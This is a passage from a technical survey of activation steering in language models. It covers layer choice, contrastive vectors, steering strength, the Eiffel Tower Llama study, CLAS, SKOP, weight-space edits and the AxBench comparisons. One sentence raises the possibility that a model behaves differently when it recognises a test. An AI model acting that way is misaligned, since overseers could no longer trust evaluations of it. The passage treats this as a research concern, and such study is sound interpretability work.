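Most methods use the activation at the last token, because attention lets it draw on everything before it. Some compute a vector for every combination of layer and token position, then pick one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. Panickssery and colleagues fixed the token position and tested every layer on held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) mentions a criterion that takes less computation, which chooses a layer partly by how well a linear boundary separates the two sets.

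Results like these made the middle layers the default, but steering there can fail. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream at each layer and counted how often the correct next token already had the highest score. In Gemma-2-2B, it never did in the first 16 of 26 layers for arithmetic, capitals and three other kinds of question. When Billa tried to change "London" answers to "Paris", steering at the middle layer did nothing, but steering at layer 22 worked. A refusal direction, by contrast, worked from the middle layer of a small Llama model.

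The highest share at any layer also predicted which concepts could be steered at all. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this share's rank correlation with the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models (1 would mean identical orderings). However, Billa measured only single-token answers, and a vector added in a late layer acts almost directly on the score of the next token. The measure may predict steering less well for behaviours that take a paragraph to show.

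### A planted confound

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound to test how much damage it could do. They took ten concepts and made two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they subtracted the average over all concepts from the concept's own average.

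With the skewed set, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the topic's direction u from the vector,

v′ = v − (v · u)u

the score recovered to 0.583. The same formula with u = (0, 1) turns the polite-reply direction (2, 1) into (2, 0).

Unlike that repair, their own method doesn't require knowing the confound. It keeps only the part of v that lies along directions where the target concept's activations are large and those of other concepts are small. It scored 0.543 on the skewed set without any topic labels, and examples of five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. However, it would not remove a confound that appears only in the target's examples, because it cannot distinguish that confound from the concept.

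### Painless Activation Steering

Writing pairs by hand takes time. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) instead uses a labelled dataset, in practice multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The software runs the model on the training questions and sorts its answers into right and wrong. It builds two sets of prompts from these answers, averages the last-token activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. It then tries different layers and strengths on validation questions and tests the best combination on new questions. A run with 4,000 questions takes about 100 seconds.

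There are three ways to build the sets. Suppose the model correctly answers that a tiger's fur is orange, but gives London as the capital of France:

| Version | Positive set | Negative set |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | Tiger question with all its options | France question with all its options |
| All answers | Tiger question, "Orange" | France question, "London" |
| Wrong only | France question, "Paris" | France question, "London" |

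Only the third version keeps the question the same, so the other two can capture any difference between questions that are easy and hard for the model.

Cui and Chen tested 18 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Nous-Hermes-2, which is based on Mistral 7B. Averaging their task results over the three models gives these gains in percentage points:

| Tasks | Full question | All answers | Wrong only |
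|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (10) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Morality (3) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alignment: TruthfulQA | 27 | 12 | 19 |
| Alignment: sycophancy | 42 | 42 | 32 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bias results are the most convincing, since they cover ten tasks and the version with matched questions did best. The main alignment figure is less convincing. According to the abstract, the versions built from the model's own answers produced a gain of 34.8%, but in the task results that gain came from the full-question version.

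The sycophancy figures are also inconsistent, because for the full-question version the reported unsteered accuracy plus the reported gain exceeds 100% on all three models. The test is questionable too. In the paper's example, a liberal user asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights, and the "correct" answer is "Nothing at all". A model can therefore score higher by contradicting the user more often, without being more honest.

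The small gains on knowledge and reasoning came almost entirely from the DeepSeek model, which had the lowest unsteered scores. Steering may have helped it answer in the expected format. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so it cannot supply the fact the model lacks for a particular question.

The sycophancy and TruthfulQA vectors also lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 and 13 points, respectively, because the automatic search had selected high strengths. With strengths of 5 or less, the average loss was about 9 points. For most other tasks the loss was small.

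### Mining via Activation Geometry

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, do without an answer key. They put the same instruction Q in front of every input p and measure how the activation m changes at the last token of the final layer:

shift = m(Q followed by p) − m(p)

In one experiment, the inputs were 80 objects and Q was whether each could be found in the desert. The researchers tested eight ways of summarising the activations, including one that also subtracted the activation for the instruction alone.

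They built two steering vectors. The first was the average shift over all inputs. The second was a difference in means. They labeled each input with the model's own answer to Q, then subtracted the average shift for "no" inputs from the average shift for "yes" inputs.

The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 12 neutral objects, such as a piano. The yes-minus-no vector changed 11 or 12 of the answers from no to yes, while the average shift changed at most two. This makes sense because the average shift mostly contains what a preceding question adds to every input, whatever the answer.

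A vector that separates "yes" from "no" just before the output might only make the word "yes" more likely. It probably does more than that, since a vector built the same way from a question about malicious prompts changed none of the neutral answers. But in open-ended writing, steering increased the number of cases that mentioned the concept by at most two out of 12. The experiment therefore shows that steering can control a yes-or-no answer, but gives much less evidence that it can control what the model writes.

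LeVi and colleagues also used these measurements to predict which of six datasets would most improve a detector of malicious prompts. The abstract reports 94.7% accuracy, but this covers only the 19 of 50 trials where the necessary averages existed. The best method that worked on all 50 was right 62% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. In both cases the researchers chose the best method using the same trials they scored it on.

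### Predicting whether a direction will work

Researchers can partly predict from the training activations whether steering will fail. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way and the two sets of activations overlapped little along the line between their averages. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested this more widely, on 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.

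They used a definition of steerability from Tan, Chanin and colleagues. For each question, the difference is the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other one. Steerability is the slope of the average difference as the steering strength rises. If the average difference is −2, 1 and 4 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 3.

The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

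SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread of positives + spread of negatives)

Here, a set's spread is the average squared distance of its members from their mean. For the polite and curt replies, ‖v‖² is 5 and the spreads are 2.5 and 0.5, so the ratio is 5 / (2.5 + 0.5) = 1.67. The second-best predictor, mean alignment, is the average cosine similarity between v and the pair differences. For the two questions, the similarities are 0.89 and 0.80, so the mean alignment is 0.85.

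| Measurement | Correlation with steerability, by model | After removing dataset effects | After removing layer effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how easily random projections separate the sets) | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many dimensions the differences fill) | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

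Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58% of the variation. This makes it a useful predictor, since it can be computed without any steering. It seems better for choosing between datasets than between layers, because its rank correlation was 0.72 after removing layer effects but only 0.56 after removing dataset effects.

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely v matched that direction. But the background features had the same distribution in both sets, so the simulation included no consistent confound.

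The ratio can mislead when the polite and curt replies also differ in length. Matching their lengths raises it from 1.67 to 4. If instead both polite replies are longer by the same amount, with activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), the direction becomes (2, 2) and the ratio rises to 8. A high ratio means that the two sets differ cleanly, but the difference may not be the intended one.

The study also covers only multiple-choice answers and does not check whether the steered text stays fluent. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) addresses a narrower problem. It uses the activations to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a single steering attempt will succeed.

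### Known and unknown behaviours

Computing a direction from labelled examples requires knowing which behaviour to look for. A researcher who suspects that a model flatters users can write pairs of examples for that behaviour, compute a direction in minutes and estimate how well it will work. But those pairs will not reveal whether the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test. A dictionary can reveal unexpected behaviour like this, because a feature for it may be among the most active on an ordinary transcript, but there may be no single feature for the behaviour the researcher cares about.

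LeVi and colleagues' method needs no labels, and they present it partly as a way to avoid the human biases in labelled examples. But someone still has to think of the question to put in front of the inputs.

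## Applying the change: operation, layer and strength

Researchers commonly apply a direction, whether it came from a dictionary or from examples, by adding it, clamping its value or removing it. They must also choose a layer, a set of tokens and usually a strength. Strength tends to be the hardest to choose, because a low value changes nothing, a high value makes the model write nonsense, and the range between them can be narrow.

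### Three operations on one activation

Take again the activation h = (3, 1) and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), for which the reading h · d is 2.6. The three operations are:

add: h + αd

clamp to a value c: h + (c − h · d)d

remove: h − (h · d)d

With α = 2 and c = 4, they give these results:

| Operation | Multiple of d added to (3, 1) | New activation | New reading along d | New reading for another token, (6, 3), which starts at 6 |
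|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 8 |
| Clamp | 1.4 | (3.84, 2.12) | 4 | 4 |
| Remove | −2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 0 |

In every case the component perpendicular to d stays at −1.8. Addition raises both tokens' components along d by the same amount, which preserves the difference between them. Clamping sets both components to the chosen value, which erases the difference and lowers any token that was already above that value. Removal, also called projection, clamps the component to zero, so there is no strength to choose. Zero may still be an unusual value. If ordinary text averages 2 along d, for example, removing d pushes the activation below its normal range.

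Clamping an SAE feature works a little differently, because the encoder supplies the current value. In the earlier four-feature dictionary, the encoder gave the feature with direction d a value of 1.1, although the activation's reading along d was 2.6. Clamping that feature to 4 therefore adds 2.9d and gives (4.74, 3.32). Setting it to zero subtracts only 1.1d, which leaves a reading of 1.5 along d, so switching off a feature is a weaker intervention than projecting out its direction. Even after a projection, later layers can write the direction back into the stream, so keeping it out requires removing it repeatedly.

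### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually start with the middle layers, because they expect the features there to be more abstract than the word-level ones at either end of the model. Billa's experiments are a reason to test a few later layers too.

Some methods steer at many layers at once. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) steers after every layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, these additions accumulate, and a strength that works at one layer will often be too high when used at all of them. With ten candidate strengths and 32 layers, tuning each layer by itself takes 320 trials, and testing every combination would take 10³². Most researchers instead use one strength for every layer.

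The choice of which tokens to steer has received less study. One can steer the prompt, the answer or both. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes its instructions. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) added the vector to every token in the prompt and the answer, and left comparing the alternatives to future work.

### Strength relative to the activations

The effect of a strength of 2 depends on the size of the activation. Adding the vector 2d to (3, 1), which has a length of 3.2, turns the activation by 13 degrees, while adding it to (30, 10) turns the activation by only 2 degrees. The angle matters because each layer rescales the stream before using it, which discards most of the information about its length. It therefore makes sense to express strength as a fraction of the usual length, or norm, of the activations at the chosen layer.

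Louapre measured these norms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. They grew roughly linearly with depth, and the norm at each layer was close to the layer's number. A strength of 8.5 is therefore almost three times the norm at layer 3, a little over half of it at layer 15, and less than a third of it at layer 27. Someone who copies a strength to another layer or model should first express it relative to the norm.

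### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre, of the AI company Hugging Face, wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open-weight model and the Eiffel Tower. Public dictionaries existed for seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Louapre searched their feature labels on Neuronpedia, discarded features for Paris, for landmarks in general and for fragments such as "iff", and was left with 19 whose top examples clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower. Layer 15, in the middle of the model, had one clear match, feature 21576.

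In manual tests, no single strength suited two different prompts. When asked who it was, the model answered as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre then ran a systematic search over strengths from 0 to 14, with 50 prompts at each. Following Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

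score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This score is zero if any of its parts is zero. An ordinary average would be misleading, because an unsteered answer with scores of 0, 2 and 2 would average 1.33 without mentioning the tower.

| Strength | Approximate fraction of the norm at layer 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under a third | Almost the same as the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | One third to two thirds | More mentions of the tower, with abrupt losses in fluency and instruction-following |
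| Above 10 | Over two thirds | Strings such as "E E E E E", and fewer mentions of the tower |

The best steering strength was 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's highest activation in the training data (4.77). Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the highest activation, which would be 24 to 48 here, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain why such high values worked on Claude. Evidently, a multiple of the highest activation that works on one model can't safely be assumed to work on another.

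On a larger set of 400 prompts, steering at 8.5 scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The average harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower every time. The steered average combines some usable answers with a majority of failures. The lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one measure.

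Repetition was a convenient warning sign because it can be measured without a judge model. Louapre calculated the share of three-token sequences that repeated earlier ones in the same answer. This share had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction-following. In short answers, a share above 0.2 usually indicated a problem. The average was 0.27 at a strength of 8.5, so even at the best setting the model was already close to collapse on many prompts.

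### Attempts to widen the range

Clamping the feature at 8.5 produced more mentions of the tower than adding 8.5, without reducing fluency. One possible reason is that once the model has written about the tower, the feature is already active and addition pushes it too far. Another is that later features counteract the added vector. Louapre tested neither explanation. Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than addition across many concepts on Gemma models, whereas Louapre tested only one concept, so clamping is worth trying but is not a general improvement.

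Louapre also made the model's choice of words less random and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. These changes improved fluency without reducing the concept score. Wu and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison because ordinary users rarely set one. The penalty reduces repetition without fixing its cause. A fair test should give the unsteered model the same settings.

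Adding more features helped very little. Louapre tried two features from layers 15 and 19, then eight from four middle layers, and set their strengths by Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next combination to test, which suits slow, noisy trials. Fluency and instruction-following rose slightly, while the concept score fell slightly. The search may have missed the best combination, or the features may have been redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 shared several of their top examples. By the end of the study, about 20% of prompts still produced a zero on at least one measure.

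### Letting the context set the strength

The two hand-tested prompts needed different strengths, and a fixed value cannot provide that. Hsu and colleagues address this failure with Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS). The direction d stays fixed, but the model's current activation determines how much of it to add:

new h = h + (c · h + b)d

The method learns the vector c and the number b separately for each layer, and the paper calls the pair a sensing vector. Suppose c = (0.5, −0.5) and b = 1. For h = (3, 1), the strength is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2, the same as in the earlier example. For h = (1, 3), it is 0.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0, so the method adds nothing at that token. If c is zero, the strength is always b, as in ordinary addition.

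To learn the sensing vectors, the researchers freeze the model and the directions, then train on prompts paired with answers that show the desired behaviour. This makes the steered model more likely to produce those answers. For example, a programming problem that names no language is paired with a solution in C++. Training took only ten pairs per task, on top of the 50 to 200 labelled prompts used to find each direction. It is also much faster than searching over fixed strengths, which requires the model to write full answers at every strength.

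Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with fixed-strength steering on four Llama and Qwen models and 11 tasks, including translation, refusal and step-by-step reasoning. CLAS did better in nearly every combination of model and task. Its average accuracy was the highest for all four models, whichever of three methods was used to compute the direction. It also matched or beat two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT (which adjusts activations), though the test limited both to very small changes and ten training answers. In another experiment, CLAS made one field of a structured output more positive and the next more negative, which a single fixed strength cannot do.

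The gain makes the method less interpretable. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the sensing vectors contain about 131,000 learned numbers. On several tasks they could steer the model even with a random direction or a single neuron at each layer, although both generally did worse than directions from probes. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that d represents the intended concept, because the sensing vectors can account for much of the steering effect.

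### Protecting attention

Steering can also damage a model by changing which earlier tokens it attends to. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The dot product of query and key gives that token a score, and the softmax converts the scores into shares of attention. (Real heads also divide the scores by a constant.)

Suppose the query is (2, 0) and two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores are 2 and 0, so the first token gets 88% of the attention. Adding a steering vector of (0, 2) to the query makes both scores 2, and the first token's share falls to 50%. If that token is a number in a maths problem, the model is then more likely to get the answer wrong.

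Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured this effect in models steered through their queries. Normally, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention in contexts of about 250 tokens. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and more so at higher strengths. Steering through queries works only by shifting attention, so preventing every shift would also prevent the steering. When the researchers removed the directions behind just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

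Their method, steering via key-orthogonal projections (SKOP), blocks only the harmful shifts. It collects differences between the keys of focus tokens and other tokens, finds the main directions of these differences, and projects them out of the steering vector. In the example, the difference is (1, −1). Removing the component along this direction from the steering vector (0, 2) leaves (1, 1), so the query becomes (3, 1) and the scores are 3 and 1. The first token still receives 88% of the attention. Real queries have many more dimensions, so attention can still move among the focus tokens or among the others. SKOP applies the correction only to the heads most prone to harmful shifts.

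Luo and colleagues report that SKOP reduced the accuracy lost on unrelated tasks five- to sevenfold while keeping over 95% of the steering effect. If ordinary steering lowered accuracy by 10 points, SKOP would lower it by 1.4 to 2. SKOP needs a sample of ordinary tasks to identify the focus tokens, but 250 examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, and examples from a single subject worked about as well as a mixture. The main limitation is that the method only covers vectors added to queries. A vector added to the residual stream, as in the Eiffel Tower study, changes queries, keys and MLP outputs, so SKOP would correct only part of the damage.

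### When a weight edit is steering

A single edit to the weights sometimes has exactly the same effect as changing the activations during every run. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. The small model tends to loop while reasoning, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, that share fell to 33% and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

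Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text, scaled to length 1, gave a looping direction u. Astra then changed the output vectors w of some neurons in two layers:

new w = w − α(u · w)u

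If u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (1, 0), the neuron's output has a component of 0.6 along u. With α = 1, w becomes (0.64, −0.48) and the component is 0. With α = 6, the value Astra chose, w becomes (−1.16, −2.88) and the component is −3, so the neuron pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it.

For a neuron with activation a, the edit therefore adds −α(u · w)a times u to the stream. In the example this coefficient is −3.6a, so the edit adds −7.2u when the activation is 2 and nothing when it is 0. The additions from all the edited neurons in a layer sum to a multiple of u, and that multiple is linear in the activations. ZhiW, Hsu and two other colleagues (2026) conclude in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. Hsu helped develop CLAS and has an interest in this reading, but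 the algebra holds regardless. The algebra also fits Shone and Dunlap's description of any MLP neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on context.

An edit to a layer's output matrix is equivalent to steering along one direction if every changed column changes by a multiple of the same vector. If the activations feeding those columns are also nearly constant, the edit reduces to adding a fixed vector. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found such a case in the same Qwen model. Briefly training a tiny set of weights concentrated the changes on the most nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels. Edits that change many columns in unrelated ways have no such equivalent. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method of this kind, which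 subtracts the weight changes of one fine-tune from those of an opposite one and often generalises further than activation steering.

Astra's logs also confirm where the difficulty lies. It found the direction in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing which neurons to edit and how strongly. Barry lists its trials on practice problems:

| Edit to the two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
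| None | About 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Stopping the neurons from writing along u helped a lot, and reversing their contribution helped more. The random-direction control suggests that the choice of u mattered and that the gain did not come from disturbing the weights in general.

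Barry replaced most of the search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program finds the smallest edit that pushes looping tokens away from u by a set amount while barely moving productive ones. Each solution took about a minute. The resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights. When Barry computed the direction from the model's own looping answers instead of Astra's short texts, the score was 47.8%. ZhiW also found that the short texts gave a substantially better direction. A trained sensing vector improved the edit further, which suggests that Astra had not found the best strengths.

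The edit removed a fault rather than teaching the model mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, its default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The fix was also incomplete. When Syed limited answers to 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7%, while one found by gradient training scored 39.5%. At full length, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, and adding a trained edit at half strength raised this to 62.2%.

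### Setting the strength on held-out prompts

For a fixed direction added at one layer, the following procedure avoids the main mistakes:

1. Run ordinary prompts through the model and record the median norm of the activations at that layer. The median is safer than the mean, because a few tokens, often including the first, can have enormous activations.
2. Divide the prompts at random into a tuning set and a test set. Include different kinds of request in both, since a strength that suits one kind may fail on another.
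3. On the tuning set, try strengths from 0.1 to 1 times the norm, then use smaller steps around the point where the behaviour first appears.
4. At each strength, score the behaviour and the quality of the answer separately, and count repeated three-token sequences. Rule out strengths at which repetition rises sharply above the unsteered level.
5. Read some of the answers. Hewitt's vector, which steered towards different tasks at different strengths, shows that a higher value may bring a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.
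6. Choose the lowest strength that gives enough of the behaviour, and look at the share of answers that fail outright as well as the average. With 50 prompts per strength, only differences above roughly 0.4 standard deviations are distinguishable from noise. With 400, the threshold is about 0.14.
7. Run the chosen strength once on the test set, alongside the unsteered model, a random direction of the same length and a plain written instruction. If no strength passes, try another layer or feature, or let the strength vary with context.

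## Measuring the effect and the damage

Steering can make a model keep mentioning the Eiffel Tower even if the chosen direction has no more effect than another disturbance of the same size, or if the model can no longer perform its usual tasks. Researchers who test for both problems usually find that steering works to some extent, but that a written instruction has the same effect with less damage.

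### What a sound test compares

A sound test runs the same prompts under several conditions, because each one rules out a different explanation for a good result:

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Unsteered model | The behaviour may have been common already |
| Random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size might have the same effect |
| Written instruction | Steering may achieve nothing that a prompt would not |
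| Held-out prompts | The chosen strength may suit only the prompts used to choose it |

Each answer then needs separate scores for the target behaviour, for following the instruction and for fluency. Including questions with known answers also helps, since a fluent and relevant answer can still be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that a steered model may keep its benchmark scores only because the steering had no effect, so a capability score means little without a behaviour score.

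Many comparisons report only the combined score that Louapre used for the Eiffel Tower, the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2. Suppose three methods each produce four answers:

| Method | Ratings (behaviour, instruction, fluency) | Average behaviour | Average instruction | Average fluency | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 2) four times | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | (2, 2, 1) four times | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
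| C | (2, 2, 2) three times, (2, 0, 0) once | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Method A has a weak effect and does no damage. Method B has a strong effect but always makes the model write awkwardly. Method C produces three perfect answers and gibberish in the fourth. Few users would consider the three methods equally good, and even separate averages for effect and damage don't show that all of C's damage is in one answer.

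### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods on open-ended answers across many concepts. They tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, sampling 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Every method that needed training data got up to 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

For the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the strength for that concept and the other five to calculate the score. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which the researchers put before the instruction. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. Some of the test texts were lookalikes that used a related word in a different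 sense.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against labelled SAE features | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
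| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Principal component of differences between examples | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Vector trained only to make the example answers likelier | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |

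(Averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the labelled SAE feature, with ties counting as half.)

Prompting outscored ReFT-r1 by a wider margin on the larger model. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting 0.698. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.630 and prompting about 1.07. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering with a vector.

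As in SAEScientist-Bench, good detection did not guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best separated the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

Inaccurate labels partly explain the low SAE scores. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature will fail the test even if the steering has a strong and consistent effect of another kind.

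### Better features and newer methods

Several researchers have since tried to improve the SAE result by choosing features more carefully. Arad and colleagues beat ReFT-r1 with their output-score filter at layer 31 of the 9B model but not at layer 20. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tagged forum posts and came close to LoRA's score. They also tested 100 random features with the original labels and got results similar to those of Wu and colleagues, so the improvement came from their features and labels rather than from an easier test.

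Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. When Jørgensen and Hansen compared only how well the answers included the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, so the remaining gap in the combined score must come mainly from steering's worse fluency and instruction-following. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. The judge model also made mistakes, sometimes giving a concept score of zero to texts that were plainly about the concept.

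Filtering does not always help. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a judge model that read descriptions of a feature's inputs and effects to decide whether the feature was suitable for steering. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of the 2B model, this raised the average score across cut-offs by 23% over no filter and by 31% over the output-score filter. This implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. The score without a filter was only 0.140, so a 23% gain brings it to about 0.17, far below the 0.731 for prompting at that layer.

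*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 for prompting on the 9B model, almost the same as the original 1.075. But at least one newer steering method, A-PSR, now scores higher than prompting. A-PSR, introduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), steers at every layer and learns to vary the strength from token to token.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, confirmed that A-PSR beats prompting on the AxBench score and also measured its side effects. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using eleven measures: fluency, relevance, strict instruction-following, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. On either model, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did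 more damage on average.

Part of the difference is visible in the separate scores for the 2B model:

| Method | Gain in behaviour | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

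(Changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2, for 50 concepts. The first three columns of numbers are for English prompts, and the last is an average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.)

A-PSR has the largest effect, but it reduces relevance more than four times as much as prompting does. The difference in means reduces relevance and fluency by almost as much as it increases the intended behaviour. With prompts in other languages, its effect on behaviour stayed the same but the damage more than doubled, which a test in English alone would not have shown.

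For this comparison, Yang and colleagues tuned each method's strength on the same English prompts they used to score it. If anything, this favours steering over prompting, which has no strength to tune.

Another way to account for damage is to require a minimum output quality. Xenos and colleagues required average fluency and instruction ratings of at least 1.0 on AxBench, then raised the minimum to 1.5. The ranking of methods stayed the same, but the gap between them, measured as improvement over the unsteered model, shrank from 186 to 46 percentage points. Steering with a principal component appeared to improve, from 96% to 119%, because the higher minimum excluded the concepts on which that method did worst. Scores that use a quality threshold should therefore be reported with the number of concepts that passed.

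### Auto Steer against prompting

AxBench does not measure whether answers are correct. Sprejer and colleagues measured this for Goodfire's Auto Steer, using 171 questions from MMLU, three from each of its 57 subjects. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before choosing an answer. They tried to induce 14 behaviours, such as being funny, formal, empathetic or misleading, with a short request in the prompt, with Auto Steer and with both, and compared the results with responses to plain questions. This produced 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and coherence of each response on a five-point scale.

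| Model and measure | Plain question | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

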